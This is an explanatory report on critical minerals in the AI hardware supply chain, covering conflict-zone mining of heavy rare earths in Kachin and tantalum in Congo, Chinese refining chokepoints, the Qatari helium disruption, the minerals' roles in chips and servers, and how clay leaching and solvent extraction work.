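# Critical minerals from conflict zones in the AI hardware supply chain

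## What makes a mineral critical, and what makes its source a conflict zone?

The computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) contain small amounts of metals that few places produce. Armed groups hold some of the mines, in northern Myanmar and the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. China refines nearly all of the world's supply of certain others and has at times refused to export them. Governments list many of these metals as critical minerals, meaning that the economy needs them and the supply could fail. Separate laws on conflict minerals cover tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The two categories only partly overlap. Gold is not on the current US critical minerals list, while gallium is on it but comes almost entirely from Chinese plants far from any war. The rare earths of northern Myanmar are critical and are mined in a civil war zone, yet the conflict-minerals laws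 do not cover them.

### From ore to server

Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium, a metal, so that magnets keep their strength when hot. Much of the world's supply comes from clay ore in Kachin State, on Myanmar's border with China. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, reports in *Outsourcing the Green Transition and Rearmament Imperative* that miners inject chemicals into the hillsides, collect the solution in ponds and precipitate the metals out of it. They then load the concentrate, a partly purified mixture of many rare earths, onto trucks bound for China.

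The refinery first chemically separates the mixture into oxides of the individual elements. Further processing turns these into high-purity metals, which manufacturers melt into alloys and shape into magnets. The magnet is a component, and the first form of the material that an electronics company would recognize. China's share grows along this chain, from about 60% of the world's rare earth mining to about 90% of separation and about 94% of magnet production, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026). The US Department of Energy's *What Are Critical Minerals and Materials?* groups the stages into upstream (exploration and extraction), midstream (separation and refining) and downstream (manufacturing).

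The supply chain ends with the server, a computer housed with thousands of others in a data center. *About the 2025 List of Critical Minerals*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), lists data storage devices among the uses of dysprosium. The most expensive parts of an AI server are usually its accelerators, chips that perform the huge numbers of multiplications in an AI model in parallel. An accelerator combines a processor and stacks of very fast memory in one package. Chip factories, or fabs, build the circuits on silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. They also use up materials that never appear in the finished chip, such as the helium that cools the wafers.

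Tantalum takes a similar route. Miners in central Africa dig an ore called coltan, refiners turn the concentrate into metal powder, and component makers turn the powder into capacitors, which store and release electric charge on a circuit board. A metal's origin often becomes hard to trace at the refinery. According to *Tantalum*, a USGS data sheet (Friedline, 2026), China supplied 47% of US imports of tantalum metal and powder in 2021–24, though it mined only about 3% of the world's tantalum in 2025. Much of that powder probably came from ore mined in other countries, which the customs figures do not identify.

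### Rare earths and by-product metals

Dysprosium is one of 17 rare earth elements. Fifteen of them are the lanthanides, which make up a single row of the periodic table. The other two are yttrium and scandium, though some classifications leave out scandium. Despite their name, rare earths are fairly abundant in the earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are uncommon, as Johnston notes in *Rare Earths*, another USGS data sheet. According to the Congressional Research Service, even a high-grade deposit is less than 10% rare earths by weight.

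In order of atomic number, the light rare earths run from lanthanum to gadolinium and the heavy ones from terbium to lutetium, with dysprosium second among the heavy ones. Yttrium is also classed as heavy by convention, although it is lighter than any lanthanide. Some ores contain more heavy rare earths than others, including ion-adsorption clays, in which the metals cling loosely to the surface of clay particles. Heavy rare earths are scarcer than light ones, and their prices reflect this. Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* gives a 2025 average of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide and $1,010 for terbium oxide. The oxide of neodymium, the main light rare earth in magnets, cost $73, and cerium oxide cost less than $2.

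Total rare earth tonnage is a poor guide to a country's importance as a supplier of particular elements. Myanmar mined about 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, under 6% of the world total of 390,000 and less than half of what the United States mined. But Myanmar's clays are rich in heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, and by 2021 the country had become China's largest single source of heavy rare earth feedstock, according to Crisis Group.

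Producers recover many critical minerals only as by-products of extracting something else. Gallium is the clearest example. Most of it comes from bauxite, the ore of aluminum, which contains on average 50 parts per million of gallium, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. At that grade, a tonne of gallium requires 20,000 tonnes of bauxite, even with perfect recovery. Nobody would mine that much ore for gallium alone, so aluminum companies decide how much bauxite to process based on the price of aluminum. A higher gallium price can lead more refineries to install recovery equipment, but it will not lead anyone to open a mine. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium and annual output is about 900 tonnes, so any shortage comes from having too few plants that extract it.

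The limit on by-product supply can be much tighter when the host mine closes. A zinc mine in Tennessee, whose concentrate went to a smelter that recovered germanium, suspended work in November 2023. The average price of germanium metal then roughly tripled, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, but the mine stayed shut, as Tolcin reports in *Germanium*. More than half of the minerals on the US critical list, including dysprosium and terbium, are at least partly by-products. Tantalum is not one of them. Miners dig coltan for the tantalum, so a high price can directly attract more miners.

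### What a critical minerals list does and does not mean

The US Energy Act of 2020 defines a critical mineral as one that is essential to the country's economy or national security, has a supply chain vulnerable to disruption, and serves a function in manufacturing whose loss would have serious consequences. The law excludes fuel minerals, water, and common sand, gravel and stone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Mineral Resources*.

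USGS applies the tests with an economic model. For the 2025 list, its analysts modeled more than 1,200 scenarios in which foreign trade in one of 84 mineral commodities breaks down, and estimated how each scenario would affect 402 US industries. They then multiplied the damage in each scenario by its probability. Commodities with a moderate or higher expected loss went onto the draft list. A commodity below that threshold could still be included if it had only one US producer.

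The list depends on advice from government departments and public comments as well as on the model. The draft had 54 minerals, and USGS's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) has 60. Arsenic and tellurium fell below the model's threshold but stayed after the Department of War pointed to their military uses. Uranium and metallurgical coal were added on the Energy Department's recommendation and phosphate on the Agriculture Department's, under a clause that lets the government set aside the usual criteria. Boron was added after comments from the public consultation. A mineral may therefore be listed because of the risk the model calculated or because a department requested it, and the list of names doesn't show which.

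A listing also doesn't mean that a mineral is scarce, since copper, lead and silicon are all on the list. Nor does it describe conditions at the mine. The law mentions military conflict and violent unrest only as possible causes of interrupted deliveries to the United States. The USGS risk ranking therefore shows very little about which purchases pay for a war. Its highest-risk group includes gallium, germanium, dysprosium and terbium. Tantalum is on the list but outside that group, even though Congo mined about 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes in 2025.

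A mineral that is not on the USGS list can also be at risk, as helium was. USGS listed helium as critical in 2018 but later dropped it because it judged domestic supply secure. The US-Israeli war with Iran then cut off exports from Qatar. In October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its own list of critical materials (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). US law defines a critical material as anything on the USGS list, plus any other material the Energy Department finds both essential to energy technology and at high risk of disruption.

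Producing countries keep lists too. IISD, a policy institute based in Canada, reports in its *Country Profile Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) that Congo declared cobalt, germanium and coltan "strategic" by ministerial decree, and that in June 2026 it adopted a longer list that adds minerals including tungsten, lithium and the rare earths. Congo exports these minerals, so it probably didn't list them for fear of losing imports.

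### Three kinds of exposure

The standard definition of a conflict zone for mineral buyers comes from guidance by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines a conflict-affected area as one with armed conflict, widespread violence or other risks of harm to people. The conflict can be a war between states, an insurgency or a civil war. *How do I identify conflict-affected and high-risk areas (CAHRAs)?*, a page from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, explains that the guidance also covers high-risk areas, a looser category that includes places with political repression, weak institutions or collapsed infrastructure. The definition lists signs to look for but names no countries, so borderline cases are open to dispute. In the guidance, which RESPECT republished as *Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, the OECD acknowledges that mining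 in such places can sustain livelihoods. It asks buyers to check their suppliers closely but does not tell them to avoid these areas.

People often use "conflict minerals" or "supply risk" for several situations that have little in common. In one, an armed group holds the mine. The Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), which has fought Myanmar's military for decades, overran the country's main rare earth belt in late 2024 and now takes the revenue. In eastern Congo, the Rwanda-backed group M23 holds the coltan mines at Rubaya. Buyers of minerals from these mines may be financing a war even when deliveries arrive on time. Supply can also stop for reasons unrelated to fighting. Landslides at a major Congolese mine helped push tantalum ore to its highest price in more than two decades, as Mining Weekly reported in *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026).

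A state that controls refining can restrict supply without a war. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and leads in germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, and in November 2025 it lifted the gallium ban for a year. Almost no gallium comes from a war zone. Most germanium doesn't either, but this is less certain because Tolcin counts Congo and Russia among the few countries with substantial deposits, and most producers publish no figures.

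War can also block shipments from a willing supplier. Qatar normally provides about 30% of the world's helium, a by-product of its natural gas. In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and Iranian strikes on Qatar's gas plants halted production. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

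| Material | Main exposure | What else bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths from Kachin | An armed group holds the mine | China does the refining and can shut the border |
| Tantalum from eastern Congo | An armed group holds the mine | Several countries refine it |
| Gallium | A state controls the refinery | Almost none comes from a war zone |
| Germanium | A state controls the refinery | Some deposits lie in Congo and Russia |
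| Helium from Qatar | War blocks transport | Strikes also hit the gas plants |

One material can have several of these problems at once. After the KIO took the Kachin mines, China closed the border to rare earths for a time, so the trade depended on both the armed group that held the mines and the government that controlled the border. These problems need different remedies. Tracing a metal to its mine can keep money from an armed group, but it does nothing about an export ban. A new refinery outside China would weaken the ban, but it might well buy its concentrate from the same armed group.

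### Chokepoints and compute governance

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly bypass. Economists often measure this control with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the percentage market shares. A country with 99% of gallium output contributes 99 × 99, or 9,801, to an index with a maximum of 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for each layer of the AI industry and found about 9,800 for gallium, 8,100 for rare earth processing and 1,150 for the use of leading AI models. US agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu counts companies for models but countries for minerals. The country is the right unit for judging who can refuse a sale, because one government licenses all Chinese firms' exports of a metal, even though several of those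 firms may compete to sell it.

The index covers only half of the definition. The other half is whether buyers can manage without the disrupted source, which depends on stocks, substitutes and money. Chipmakers have so far been able to bear the cost of losing 30% of the world's helium supply, even though they have almost no substitute for the gas. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist told Marketplace for *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes Nvidia's chips, said in June 2026 that it expected no significant impact. Petroni and Orru found in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that chip companies could outbid nearly every other user and that underground caverns held more than a year of the industry's needs. By July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium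 and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. In November the Qatari supply was still missing and one American chipmaker reported that a supplier was rationing helium, but a chemist who spoke to Marketplace had heard of no plant closing.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centers to monitor, limit or direct AI development, such as by refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival country. Its advocates argue that compute suits this purpose because governments can detect it, count it and deny it to others, and because so few companies make the chips. Akimitsu credits this argument to Sastry and colleagues (2024). Those companies have their own suppliers, and China's government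 is the one best placed to refuse sales of gallium and the heavy rare earths.

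## Which minerals does AI hardware use, and what do they do there?

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI accelerator, contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*. Most are present only in trace amounts. Engineers usually chose each one for a single physical property, which largely determines how easily another material could replace it.

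### Inside the chip

A chip is mostly silicon, so pure that fewer than one atom in a billion is foreign. A transistor works as a switch because a voltage on a nearby electrode can turn the current through its silicon on and off. Germanium improves some of these switches. Its atoms are larger than silicon's, so when a fab grows a silicon-germanium alloy at both ends of a transistor's silicon channel, the alloy squeezes the silicon in between, which lets positive charges move through it faster. In the newest transistor design, the fab stacks thin sheets of silicon with silicon-germanium between them and then etches the alloy away, so part of the germanium ends up in the factory's waste.

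Copper wires connect the transistors, but copper atoms ruin silicon if they diffuse into it. Chipmakers have therefore traditionally used tungsten for the contacts, the lowest connections, which touch the transistors themselves. They deposit the metal from a gas, tungsten hexafluoride, which reaches the bottom of holes only tens of nanometers wide. Strong bonds between tungsten atoms give the metal a melting point of about 3,400°C and keep the atoms from drifting when current flows. Chipmakers have started to use molybdenum or cobalt in some contacts, so tungsten can be replaced here, although changing a metal in a working process takes years of testing.

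*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) lists tungsten, tantalum and tin as essential to chip fabrication. Tantalum is used in capacitors and in a thin lining that stops copper atoms from leaking out of the chip's wires. Tin is the main ingredient of the solder that joins chips to boards.

### On the server board

Electricity arrives at a server rack at tens or hundreds of volts, but a processor runs on about one volt. Converters lower the voltage by using transistors to switch the current on and off hundreds of thousands of times a second or more. Each switch wastes a little energy as heat, because for an instant the transistor carries current while it still has a voltage across it.

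Gallium nitride, a compound of gallium and nitrogen, reduces this loss. It can withstand an electric field roughly ten times as strong as silicon can, so a much thinner layer can block the same voltage. A thinner layer has less resistance and less charge to move each time it switches. Texas Instruments (2026) gives lower switching losses as the reason to use gallium nitride in server power supplies. ROHM, a Japanese chipmaker, says it works best at 100 to 650 volts and recommends silicon carbide, which contains no gallium, for higher voltages and currents. Both companies sell these parts, but the physics is not in dispute. How quickly data centers will adopt gallium nitride is less certain. Signal Integrity Journal's *From Chargers to Data Centers* describes the partnerships that Nvidia and several power-chip makers began in 2025 as only the start of large-scale use.

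These partnerships concern a new 800-volt system for distributing power inside the data center. Heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts takes about 1,850 amperes at 54 volts, a common level today, but only 125 amperes at 800. The cables can be much thinner, which saves copper, but the new design uses more gallium. TechInsights' *Power semiconductor for datacenter power distribution* (2026) forecasts that high-voltage distribution will begin in 2027 and that the average value of the power chips in a rack will rise from about $2,300 in 2025 to $7,600 by 2031.

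A server's power supply contains far less gallium than copper. Manufacturers grow the gallium nitride as a film on a silicon wafer. A film five micrometers thick on a 200-millimeter wafer contains less than a gram of gallium, and one wafer yields thousands of transistors. The growing process wastes more gallium than ends up in the film.

Heavy rare earths appear on the same board, in ceramic capacitors. A processor's demand for current can jump within nanoseconds, faster than a converter can respond, so thousands of these capacitors near the processor store charge to meet it. Each capacitor is a stack of ceramic layers, often hundreds, with films of nickel in between. The ceramic is barium titanate, which stores a lot of charge for its size. Manufacturers fire the stack in a furnace with very little oxygen to keep the nickel from oxidizing, but this also removes some oxygen atoms from the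 ceramic. The resulting gaps are electrically charged. Under voltage, they slowly drift to one side of the layer, until current leaks through and the capacitor fails.

Small additions of dysprosium, holmium or yttrium, usually around 1% of the ceramic or less, slow this drift and make the capacitor last much longer. Atoms of these elements are the right size to replace either barium or titanium in the crystal. *Rare earth elements*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists lanthanum as an additive to barium titanate for electronics, but lanthanum atoms are larger and fit only in barium's place. Lanthanum is therefore a poor substitute in these capacitors, even though it is much cheaper.

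### In the network

Training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results. Copper cables carry the signals over a few meters, and light carries them farther. Silicon is nearly useless as a light source because its electrons must change momentum as well as energy to emit light, and they nearly always lose the energy as heat instead. Electrons in gallium arsenide can emit light without changing momentum, and lasers made of it serve links of up to about 100 meters. Longer links use lasers of indium phosphide, whose light-emitting layers also contain some gallium.

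The light then travels through glass fiber. It stays inside because the core of the fiber bends light slightly more than the surrounding glass does, so a ray striking the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back. Germanium dioxide in the core produces this difference and absorbs almost none of the infrared light that networks use. According to the IEA, germanium has few substitutes in high-performance fiber. Manufacturers can instead make the core from pure silica and add fluorine to the glass around it, but that fiber costs more.

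Germanium is also often used at the receiving end, where a thin film of it detects infrared light that would pass through silicon. A silicon-germanium chip often amplifies the resulting signal. In the chip's transistors, the share of germanium rises across the middle layer, which creates a built-in electric field that speeds up the electrons.

Many of the lasers also need an isolator, which lets light out but stops reflections from getting back in and disturbing the beam. Its working part is usually a garnet crystal that contains iron and rare earths such as terbium. Signals that travel long distances between data centers pass through amplifiers that contain erbium, another heavy rare earth. A separate laser feeds energy to the erbium atoms, which release it as extra light at the signal's wavelength. Each of these parts contains very little rare earth but depends on it to function.

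### Drives, fans and the rest of the building

Data centers keep much of their bulk storage on hard drives, in which a coil between permanent magnets swings the reading arm across the disk. Electronics Era lists this mechanism among the common uses of rare earth magnets, and the IEA lists data center servers and cooling fans as other uses. AI servers read most of their working data from flash memory, which has no moving parts and doesn't need these magnets.

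The strongest of these magnets are made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Iron supplies most of the magnetism. Neodymium holds the magnetization along a single axis, because the lopsided electron clouds of its atoms fit the crystal best in one orientation. A magnet's coercivity is the strength of the opposing magnetic field needed to cancel its magnetization.

Heat shakes the atoms and weakens the hold on their magnetic direction, so coercivity falls long before the alloy reaches about 310°C, where it stops being a permanent magnet. This matters most in motors, because the coils that turn a motor also produce a field that opposes its magnets. If the magnets get too hot, that field reverses the magnetization in parts of them, and those parts stay reversed after the motor cools.

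Dysprosium and terbium can replace neodymium in the crystal. At room temperature, dysprosium holds the magnetization in its direction about twice as firmly as neodymium does, and terbium about three times as firmly, which helps the magnet stay magnetized when it heats up. The IEA reports that high-performance magnets of this family can work at up to 230°C. But both elements add to the price, and their magnetism points against that of the iron, so every addition makes the magnet weaker. Magnet makers therefore add only as much as the application requires, and newer methods concentrate the additive at the edges of the crystal grains, where the magnetization starts to reverse.

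A magnet needs more dysprosium the hotter it gets and the stronger the magnetic field opposing it. An electric car's motor can heat its magnets well above 100°C. A hard drive usually stays below about 60°C, so its magnets need little or no dysprosium, although USGS lists data storage among the metal's uses. Many cooling fans don't need rare earths because cheap ferrite magnets, made mainly of iron oxide, are strong enough for a small motor.

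Copper is the building's most important critical mineral by weight. It conducts electricity better than any other metal except silver, and it is used throughout the cables and transformers. Van de Graaf (2025) writes in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that the copper in one very large campus can come close to a medium-sized mine's yearly output. The backup batteries contain lithium.

### The machines that make the chips

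Equipment makers coat the walls of etching chambers with yttrium oxide, which erodes much more slowly than quartz or aluminum oxide. Inside the chamber, a fab cuts the circuit pattern into the wafer with a plasma, an electrically charged gas that often contains fluorine. The plasma also attacks the chamber walls, and a single particle that falls from a wall can spoil a chip. Fluorine turns the silicon in quartz into a gas, so a bare quartz wall would gradually disappear, but it reacts with yttrium to form a solid that stays in place.

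Chipmaking equipment uses permanent magnets to move wafers. In a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, electric motors accelerate the wafer quickly and position it to within nanometers. Strong magnets give these motors more force for their weight. The coils run close to the magnets and heat them, so designers often choose grades with high coercivity (resistance to demagnetization), which usually contain some dysprosium or terbium. Vacuum pumps and the robots that carry wafers between machines also contain permanent magnets. In the most advanced lithography machines, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin to produce the ultraviolet light that projects the pattern.

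Fabs use up some inputs with every wafer, including helium, tungsten hexafluoride and the gas from which they deposit germanium. If deliveries of any of these stop, production stops when the stock runs out. But the magnets containing dysprosium in a lithography machine last for many years, so losing the dysprosium supply would first delay new machines and some repairs, slowing the growth of chip production before reducing current output. Yttrium coatings fall between these cases because plasma wears them down and parts need occasional recoating.

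A manufacturer needs new capacitors and lasers, which contain metals such as dysprosium and gallium, for every server it builds. Once a data center has bought a server, it can run it for years and needs more of these metals only for spare parts.

### Data centers' share of demand

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated how much of several minerals data centers will need in 2030. The Oregon Group, an investment research firm, gives the shares and main uses in *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*.

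| Mineral | Data center demand in 2030, as a share of the world's total demand in 2024 | Main uses in data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% | Power distribution, network cables, cooling |
| Silicon | 2% | Processors and memory |
| Rare earths | 3% | Magnets in fans, motors and hard drives; optical parts |
| Gallium | 11% | Power converters and radio-frequency parts |

The estimate is 512,000 tonnes for copper and 75,000 tonnes for silicon. Van de Graaf presents the 2% figures as shares of 2030 demand, but they are 2030 quantities divided by 2024 totals. Total demand will probably grow by 2030, so the real shares would be smaller. The IEA expects demand for the four main magnet metals (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, which would reduce a 3% share to little more than 2%.

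The estimates also cover all data centers, including those that stream films and store email, so AI's own share is lower still. But they include only what goes into data centers, not the magnets in chip factories and power stations.

All of this depends on how many data centers companies build. *Energy demand from AI* describes the main scenario in the same IEA study, in which data centers' electricity use doubles to about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's consumption. According to Van de Graaf, the highest published estimate for 2030 is nearly seven times the lowest, and the industry discloses little about its use of minerals. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030. The IEA considers the fastest near-term growth scenarios less likely than before because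 of equipment bottlenecks, but thinks growth could be faster after 2030.

The gallium figure deserves the most caution. The IEA gives it as a possible maximum, "up to 10% of today's supply", which would be about 90 tonnes at the current rate of output. Power transistors alone could hardly use that much, because at less than a gram of gallium per wafer, 90 tonnes would be enough for more than 100 million wafers, far more than the industry makes. Production waste and the much thicker gallium arsenide wafers used for lasers would account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Data centers clearly matter more as customers for gallium than for any other mineral on this list, but the size of their share is uncertain.

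### Does AI "run on" heavy rare earths?

Rare earths go mostly to products other than AI hardware, although writers often say that AI runs on them, and sometimes on the heavy ones in particular. Electric car motors alone took 9% of the four magnet rare earths in 2024, according to the IEA, which expects their share to reach 18% by 2030. Conventional cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and household appliances also use large amounts.

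In the same study, the IEA equates the 57,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets that China exported in 2025 to the contents of 6,700 AI data centers, 6,400 offshore wind turbines or 20 million electric cars. That works out to about 8.5 tonnes of magnets per data center, slightly less than in one offshore turbine and about as much as in 3,000 electric cars. Electric car sales exceeded 17 million in 2024. Those cars contain about as much magnet material as 5,700 AI data centers, far more large sites than the industry opens in a year.

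These comparisons count all four magnet metals together. Data centers probably account for an even smaller share of demand for dysprosium and terbium alone, because cars and turbines need magnets that resist heat and strong opposing fields, while drives and fans mostly do not. Events in 2025 are consistent with this. After China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April, the companies that had to slow or stop production for lack of magnets were carmakers, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

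AI hardware's small share of dysprosium demand does not make the metal dispensable. Ceramic capacitors are probably AI's most important direct use of dysprosium, because every server contains thousands of them and no additive outside the heavy rare earths and yttrium works as well. The optical isolators are a similar case. Electronics companies can also afford to outbid carmakers because they need such small quantities. Akimitsu argues that, in general, a higher price for an input of this kind barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the danger is being unable to get it at all.

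Much of the remaining dependence is indirect, through the motors and coated chambers of chip factories and through the power supply. Permanent magnets let wind turbines do without a gearbox, one of the parts most likely to fail. Akimitsu argues that a shift to renewable electricity therefore deepens AI's reliance on minerals. Gas-fired power also depends on a heavy rare earth, yttrium. The blades of a large gas turbine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and a ceramic coating of zirconium oxide helps protect them. Without yttrium, the coating would change its crystal structure as the turbine heats and cools, and would crack off. The United States has more than 40% of the world's data centers, and their power still comes largely from natural gas, according to Van de Graaf.

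## How are heavy rare earths mined in Kachin and turned into magnets?

Most of the world's dysprosium, terbium and yttrium comes from clay. In warm, wet regions, rain slowly turns granite near the surface into clay and frees the rare earths in some of the granite's minerals. The freed atoms are ions with a positive charge, so they cling to the clay's negatively charged surfaces. According to the IEA, these ion-adsorption clays are widespread in southern China and also occur in Myanmar, Laos, Malaysia, Madagascar and Brazil.

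A clay is rich in heavy rare earths only if the granite beneath it held them in minerals that weather easily. Most hard-rock ores contain mainly light rare earths. Bastnaesite, the ore at the large mines of Bayan Obo in China and Mountain Pass in California, contains very little dysprosium. Xenotime, a phosphate mineral, contains plenty, but a refinery needs heat and strong chemicals to break it down. The clays usually contain well under 1% rare earths, but miners can skip crushing and grinding because a salt solution at ordinary temperature washes the metals out. The solution leaves most of the cerium, one of the cheapest rare earths, in the ground because oxygen near the surface has turned it into an insoluble oxide.

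### Leaching a hillside

Miners in Kachin use in-situ leaching, washing the metals out of the hill without digging up the clay. In Global Witness' *Myanmar's poisoned mountains* (2022), a mine worker says that he and his colleagues clear the vegetation, drill holes into the slope and inject a solution of ammonium sulfate, a common fertilizer.

Inside the hill, ammonium ions push the rare earth ions off the clay and take their places. An ammonium ion has one positive charge and a rare earth ion has three, so it takes three ammonium ions to replace one rare earth ion (REE stands for any rare earth):

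clay·REE³⁺ + 3 NH₄⁺ → clay·(NH₄⁺)₃ + REE³⁺

The reaction can also run backward, so miners inject far more ammonium than the rare earths alone would require. The solution seeps down through the clay, and pipes or tunnels near the foot of the slope carry it into ponds. Leaching generally takes 150 to 400 days, according to the Stimson Center's *Rare Earth Mining in Myanmar Expands to TNLA-Held Territory* (2026).

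At the ponds, workers add a chemical such as oxalic acid, which combines with the dissolved rare earths to form a solid that sinks:

2 REE³⁺ + 3 H₂C₂O₄ → REE₂(C₂O₄)₃ + 6 H⁺

The hydrogen ions on the right make the leftover liquid acidic. Heating the solid drives off the carbon and leaves a powder of mixed rare earth oxides, the main form in which Myanmar exports its concentrate. The powder sold for an average of $24.71 a kilogram in February 2025, according to Adamas Intelligence's *What impact will Myanmar's export tax have on rare earth prices*. That is about a tenth of the 2025 price of pure dysprosium oxide, because the powder is mostly cheaper rare earths and the buyer still has to separate them.

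Nearly all the Kachin mines are in Chipwi township. The think tank ISP-Myanmar (2025) found from interviews and maps that trucks take concentrate from these mines through informal border gates and one official trade station to Tengchong in China's Yunnan province. A smaller group of mines in Momauk township, farther south, uses another gate.

### Why separation is the hard step

The refinery dissolves the powder in acid, usually hydrochloric acid in China. The solution then contains a dozen or more metals that behave almost identically. Rare earth atoms differ mainly in the number of electrons in an inner shell, which plays little part in chemical bonds, and nearly all of them form ions with a charge of +3. The most useful difference for separating them is the size of the ion, which shrinks by about 1% from one lanthanide to the next.

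Solvent extraction uses this difference. The refinery mixes the solution with an oily liquid containing an organic acid that binds rare earth ions. The smaller, heavier ions bind slightly more strongly, so more of them move into the oil. When the mixing stops, the oil floats to the top and the refinery can draw off each layer.

One round achieves little. A metal's distribution ratio, D, is its concentration in the oil divided by its concentration in the water. The separation factor for two metals, A and B, is the ratio of their distribution ratios:

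β = D_A / D_B

For neighboring rare earths, β is often only between 1.5 and 3. Suppose it is 2 and that the refinery starts with equal amounts of A and B and equal volumes of oil and water. Even with well-chosen acidity, the oil ends up with about 59% of the A and 41% of the B.

Refineries therefore connect many mixing tanks in a row. The oil flows one way and the water the other, and each tank improves a little on the one before. To produce both metals at 99.9% purity, the ratio of A to B has to go from 1:999 at one end of the row to 999:1 at the other, which is a change of about a millionfold. Each tank can change the ratio by a factor of β at best, so the minimum number of tanks is

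ln(1,000,000) / ln(2) ≈ 20

A row this short would work only if the refinery sent almost all the metal back through it and took out almost no product. A working plant needs several times as many tanks, plus another row for every further division of the mixture. A full refinery has hundreds of tanks, and a change of acidity or flow in one gradually disrupts the tanks around it. The IEA reports that companies outside China lack good data on how the metals divide between the two liquids and can wait years for some equipment. Refineries also mix concentrates from different countries in the same tanks, which makes the finished metal hard to trace.

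### From oxide to magnet

Ceramics makers can use the separated oxide directly, so the dysprosium in an AI server's capacitors never becomes metal. Capacitors take only a small part of the supply. About 94% of dysprosium goes into permanent magnets, according to a European Commission figure cited in EarthRights International's *Kachin, a Sacrifice Zone for the Green Transition* (2025).

Magnets are made from rare earth metals, so metal makers first remove the oxygen from the oxides. They either pass an electric current through the oxide in a bath of molten salt or use a more reactive metal, typically calcium. The magnet maker melts the rare earth metals with iron and boron and pours the alloy onto a cold, spinning wheel, where it freezes into thin flakes. Mills grind the flakes into a powder so fine that most grains are single crystals. A press then compacts the powder inside a strong magnetic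 field, which turns the grains so that their preferred magnetic directions line up. The grains fuse into a solid block in a furnace at roughly 1,000°C. The manufacturer cuts the block to shape, coats it against rust and magnetizes it.

Manufacturers can add dysprosium to the melt with the other metals, or they can coat the finished block with it and heat the block so that the dysprosium seeps in and concentrates at the edges of the grains. EarthRights International interviewed industry experts and assumed that a magnet for an electric car motor is about 2% dysprosium and 1% terbium by weight, although academic papers give as much as 3.5% for dysprosium. The IEA estimates that one such motor contains two to four kilograms of magnets, which at 2% would include 40 to 80 grams of dysprosium.

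### The move from Jiangxi

In-situ leaching came to Kachin from China, where companies had used it for years around Ganzhou in Jiangxi province. People there reported more than 100 landslides, according to Global Witness. Chinese officials estimated that cleaning up the industry's damage in Jiangxi would cost 38 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) and that full recovery could take a century.

China had set quotas on mining these clays since 2006, but illegal mines were common. In 2016 the authorities began closing many of the Ganzhou mines, legal and illegal, but the refineries still needed concentrate. Myanmar had similar clays just across the border, and the armed group in control there imposed few or no environmental safeguards, according to Crisis Group.

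Much of the workforce moved as well. Roskill, a commodity research firm cited by Global Witness, estimated that as many as 16,000 people went from Ganzhou to Myanmar to mine rare earths between 2016 and 2019. In a 2018 survey, residents said each mine employed 30 to 100 people, almost half of them Chinese. The Chinese workers held the skilled jobs, while workers from Myanmar, including children, did most of the manual labor. Myanmar law forbids foreign investment in small and medium-sized mines, so the Chinese investors worked through local companies tied to militia leaders. China Southern Rare Earth Group, a Chinese state-owned refiner, came to import 70% of its raw material from Myanmar and got the rest from recycling, according to research by a Chinese customs official.

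The closures sped up a move that had already begun. ISP-Myanmar found eight mining sites in Kachin that dated from 2013 to 2015, before the crackdown, and counted 95 new ones for 2018 alone. China paid Myanmar about $4.2 billion for rare earths between 2017 and 2024, which is less than the officials' estimate for cleaning up Jiangxi. Global Witness found no comparable estimate for Kachin.

### How fast the mines have grown

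Myanmar's rare earth exports to China rose from roughly $1.5 million in 2014 to around $780 million in 2021, according to Crisis Group. They peaked at $1.4 billion in 2023. ISP-Myanmar's *Myanmar Exported USD 620M Worth of Rare Earths to China in 2025* (2025) reports exports of $620 million in the first nine months of 2025. Exports had fallen sharply for some months after the KIO took the main mining belt.

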